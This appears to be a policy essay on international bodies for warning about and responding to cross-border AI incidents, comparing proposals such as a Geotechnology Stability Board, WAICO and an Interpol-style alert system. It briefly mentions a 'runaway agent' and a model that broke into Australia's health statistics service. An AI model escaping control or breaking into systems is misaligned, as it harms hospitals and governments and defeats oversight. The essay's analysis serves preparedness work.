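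Incidents can spread faster than diplomats can respond, as WannaCry did when it reached 100 countries in a day. The best objection to relying on an international organisation instead is that it would also be too slow. Chatham House expects forums that work by consensus to be too slow, although it thinks their members can agree on common terms between crises. But a standing body can pass on a message without deliberating, as the IAEA's duty staff can when a state reports a nuclear accident. The speed of incidents is therefore a reason to have a body whose staff act under rules agreed in advance, for emergencies that unfold over hours or days. If the damage is done in minutes, only automatic measures inside companies' own systems would be quick enough.

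To see why partial information matters, suppose 1 in 1,000 unusual events is the start of an emergency. A Brazilian hospital notices strange logins, a cloud company in Singapore notices an unusual customer, and testers in London know that a new model can carry out this kind of attack. If each sign is ten times as likely in an emergency as otherwise, someone who sees only one sign should put the probability of an emergency at about 1%, while someone who sees all three should put it at about 50%, provided the signs are independent.

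One objection to creating a new institution is that existing bodies could share information with one another instead. Governments increasingly prefer adapting old institutions to founding new ones, and *International AI Institutions* warns that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often overlook this. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN's technology office could also write a protocol for cross-border AI incidents. Neither step would need a treaty.

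Even so, somebody must have the job of comparing what the hospital, the cloud company and the testers know. No existing body clearly has that job, and governments that distrust one another belong to different bodies. This gap is probably real, but a small office shared by several organisations could fill it, so it doesn't show that governments need a new organisation.

Cooperation is much less certain. Companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, and governments may treat some of it as a military secret. But a warning desk may need little more than a telephone number that somebody answers at night and a short first message. States agreed on the nuclear notification convention within five months partly because it required so little of them. The desk could also send detailed warnings only to those who report their own incidents, but then countries with nothing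 to report would not get them, and some of those countries are badly exposed. It is reasonable to expect cooperation with a body that forwards messages, but much less so with one that needs to read developers' logs.

The benefits are hard to estimate. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost large American companies more than $5 billion by some estimates, so a body costing $50 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented a tenth of the losses from one such event every ten years. But CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, and it is hard to see how officials in another country could have prevented even a tenth of the losses.

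The body could also do harm. It could raise mistaken alarms, its reports could be stolen, and governments might neglect their own preparations because they thought somebody else was keeping watch. Such neglect would be most likely if members rarely tested the system. The premise is therefore easier to defend for a small body with regular drills than for a large one that promises to keep the world safe.

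### What people have proposed

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). National regulators and standard-setting bodies would pool their expertise to prevent AI crises and stop them from spreading. The board would deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial authorities deal with the most important banks. Unlike the Financial Stability Board, which has no comparable power, it could have an extremely dangerous model taken down after publication, but this would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

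Eleonore Pauwels proposed a Global Foresight Observatory in *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* (2019), a report for the United Nations University. The UN would convene governments, companies and researchers to foresee dangers that arise when AI is combined with other technologies, such as genetic engineering. This could help a health ministry decide what to prepare for, but would not help it detect an attack that had already begun.

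Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a researcher on AI policy, suggested modelling alerts about AI systems on Interpol's red notices. With a red notice, Interpol asks police around the world to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person, and each country decides what legal weight to give the request. Some governments have misused these notices to pursue political opponents, so Interpol reviews requests before it publishes them. AI alerts would need a similar check, or a government could use them to drive out a foreign competitor. Interpol's orange notice, which warns of a serious and imminent threat to public safety, may be a better model, because police can't arrest an AI system, which may be running in many places at once.

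Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, has described a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modeled on the IAEA. It would promote beneficial uses of AI and enforce a few "red lines", for example against systems that people cannot control or contain. Its inspectors would have a harder job than the IAEA's, because software is much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

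At an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists called for agreements under which national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents, set tripwires and prepare contingency plans. These authorities would cooperate through an international body, which would first ensure that states adopted a minimum set of these measures. The body could later help enforce safety standards by making market access depend on compliance.

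Chatham House would prefer to have the documents ready before governments agree to a new organisation. Negotiators would settle the main duties, wording and means of enforcement in a draft, divided into parts that governments could match to the crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators that warm the climate. American officials had a full draft years before governments were willing to adopt it. This is encouraging, but the amendment added to a successful treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and AI negotiators have no such treaty to amend.

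Geoff Mulgan and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory in 2023. According to *International AI Institutions*, its staff would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, and publish an annual report. Officials could use the register during an emergency to find out who relies on a failing model, although the proposal is mainly about providing evidence for policy.

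| Proposal | What it would mainly do | What it leaves out or barely covers |
|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board | Stability management and response coordination | Routine messages between rival armed forces |
| Global Foresight Observatory | Long-range forecasting and preparation | Warnings of actual incidents, and the response to them |
| Alerts modelled on red notices | Early warning | Finding the danger and organising help |
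| International Artificial Intelligence Agency | Enforcement of red lines | Misunderstandings between armed forces |
| Venice agreements | Notification, tripwires and contingency plans | Public declarations of an emergency |
| Chatham House's protocols | Response coordination, with back-channels between governments | A single office with authority over the whole response |
| Global AI Observatory | Data for stability management | Urgent warnings and response |

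No proposal covers every function, which is not necessarily a fault. Most of them give more detail about what an institution would do than about why a developer would tell it the truth, and this is the larger gap.

### Who already does part of the work

| Body | Mandate | Members | Power to demand information | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | The panel assesses research, and governments discuss policy in the Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; the Dialogue is open to all UN members | None | No urgent warnings, and no mandate on military AI |
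| OECD | Common definitions and principles, and a monitor of reported incidents | 38 countries, mostly rich | None over developers | Learns of incidents from the news |
| Network of national AI institutes | Joint research and testing | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya | None as a network; most institutes rely on agreements with developers | No formal role in emergencies, and no China |
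| EU AI Office | Supervision of general-purpose models | Part of the European Commission, which acts for 27 countries | Yes, including documents and access to models, backed by fines | No duty to warn countries outside the EU |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Training, access to AI and industrial cooperation | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | None among its stated tasks | No task of warning about incidents, and no United States |
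| Frontier Model Forum | Exchange of information on flaws and threats between companies | Mostly large American developers | None beyond what members agree to share | No seat for governments or potential victims |

The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that can compel a developer to answer questions. A Peruvian hospital might benefit if European officials chose to share what they learned, but it has no right to the information.

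The UN panel has the widest support but works too slowly for early warning. People often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports summarise what scientists know. *International AI Institutions* cites the objection that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments, and that AI researchers agree on much less. AI researchers also often can't get data from companies. An annual report could still help governments agree, before an incident, on what counts as dangerous. Chatham House suggests the panel could review after an incident how well prevention had worked.

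WAICO is the newest of these bodies. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Others joined soon afterwards. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) dates the vote to 6 November. No G7 or EU country joined at the signing, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

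SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's priorities as helping members build AI capacity, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work. None of these is an emergency function, but WAICO's council can create working groups, so WAICO could take on incident warnings without a new organisation. Its members cover nearly half the world's population by one Chinese estimate, which would give its warnings wide reach. However, most members have limited technical capacity, and American developers would have little reason to share their secrets with WAICO.

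### What governments want

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow anything meant to control or stifle it. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) adds that he had repeatedly warned that international governance could hold his country back in its race with China. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he called AI "almost completely good" but acknowledged "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

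The position was not new. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay had cast the only votes against appointing the UN panel's experts.

Serious arguments support the American position. Many of the leading developers are American, so the United States would bear much of the burden of any global rule. A rival might sign the same rule and break it in secret. A treaty that nearly 200 governments had to renegotiate could not keep up with a technology that changes within months. American voters can also remove their own government but not the head of an international agency.

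These arguments against giving a foreign body control over developers have less force against a desk that only forwards warnings, and the United States has already agreed to exchange warnings with China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" at the Shenzhen meeting. American officials could still refuse to join for fear that the desk would later gain stronger powers, as the WHO did after SARS.

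According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping presented WAICO in July as an answer to the demands of developing countries. China says all states should help make the rules, with the UN at the centre, and each should keep control of AI on its own territory. It also objects that other governments use national security as a pretext for restricting trade in technology. In November its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

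An organisation that campaigns for open access to AI would serve China's own interests by helping it argue against US export controls. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China and on Chinese companies' use of such chips abroad, as The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reported. SESEC does not settle whether WAICO will give its members a real say or lead them to adopt Chinese standards. A body founded on respect for sovereignty would also struggle to demand logs from a Chinese developer. The US and Chinese governments both seem likely to resist letting foreigners inspect their companies.

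Most countries have no frontier developer but can still be harmed by an incident. Australians, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested the model that got into their government's health statistics service. At WAICO's launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said "every nation needs a seat at the table". At a minimum, this would mean that a government at risk should hear about a danger as soon as the developer's own government does.

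A government that learns of a runaway agent on its territory may have a duty under international law to warn the countries the agent threatens, by analogy with the *Corfu Channel* case (1949). In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The analogy is weaker if only the developer knows about the agent, because the ruling depended on what Albania's government knew.

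Some of these countries want more than warnings. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Countries have bargained for similar access in public health. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories in 2007 because companies abroad could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed to link sample sharing to vaccine access. After an AI break-in at its hospitals, a government might likewise ask for help with repairs in exchange for sharing the evidence.

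An equal right to warnings does not require equal access to technical details, which some governments could use in hacking operations of their own.

### Four design choices

A single body would spare victims from working out whom to call, as British hospitals had to during WannaCry. But if one organisation ran both an emergency line and negotiations over access to chips, a government angry about chips might stop answering the line. With several bodies, a dispute in one is less likely to stop the others from working.

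Separate bodies could agree on one form for first messages and share a contact list. They could also run two emergency desks, so that one could take over if the other failed, provided the two didn't depend on the same cloud company.

Combining warning with enforcement lets staff demand information but makes people less willing to volunteer it. In the earlier example, where help is worth 2, disclosure costs 10 and being caught hiding an incident costs 20, reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above 40%. If the body also imposes a fine of 6 for the incident itself, whether the developer confesses or is caught, the threshold rises to (10 + 6 − 2)/(20 + 6), or 54%. The body would have to add a penalty of 9 for hiding the incident to bring the threshold back to 40%.

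American aviation deals with this by having pilots report to NASA while the FAA keeps the power to punish. The IAEA puts its safeguards inspectors and accident staff in different departments, which is cheaper than using two agencies but requires more trust that the departments will not share information. Separation also has a drawback, because the staff who collect reports might receive five about the same reckless developer and be unable to stop it. An enforcement body could still investigate using evidence it had found itself.

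A small group of powerful members can decide faster than a large group. *International AI Institutions* says that small groups such as the G7 often make progress sooner because their members already agree on a good deal. Suppose each member had a 95% chance of approving an alert within a day, independently of the others, and approval had to be unanimous. A group of five would then issue the alert within a day 77% of the time, WAICO's 38 members would do so 14% of the time, and the UN's 193 members would almost never do so.

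A body open to every state has to let an official issue the alert first and answer to the members afterwards, as the WHO does. This saves time but gives one person a great deal of power. A small group of states avoids that problem, but countries outside it may hear nothing until they are affected, and may then mistake an accident for an attack. Developers will also report less to a body with wide membership if they think hostile governments are reading. A small group could handle the technical evidence while duty officers sent instructions to every country at risk.

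Secrecy also encourages reporting. In the same example, if a confidential channel cut the developer's disclosure losses from 10 to 2, help worth 2 would offset them, and the developer would have no reason to stay silent even if the chance of discovery were small. But hospitals cannot disconnect a system they have not been warned about, and ministers who learn of a danger privately cannot be sure that others will act. Public alerts solve both problems, but they cause the developer losses that make the next one more reluctant to report.

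Warning people privately first, as with an emergency declaration, is hardly possible when thousands of organisations have to act. An alert to disconnect a particular model also identifies its developer, even if it doesn't name the company.

The body would therefore need a way to notice incidents that developers do not disclose. Chatham House suggests that outsiders monitor how AI systems behave in public for unusual patterns, as financial regulators monitor trading before they examine a firm's records. Such monitoring would miss unreleased models, and both the Hugging Face attack and the break-in at the Australian health service began during developers' internal work. In such cases, the first outsider to notice may be the victim, who needs to know where to report the incident.
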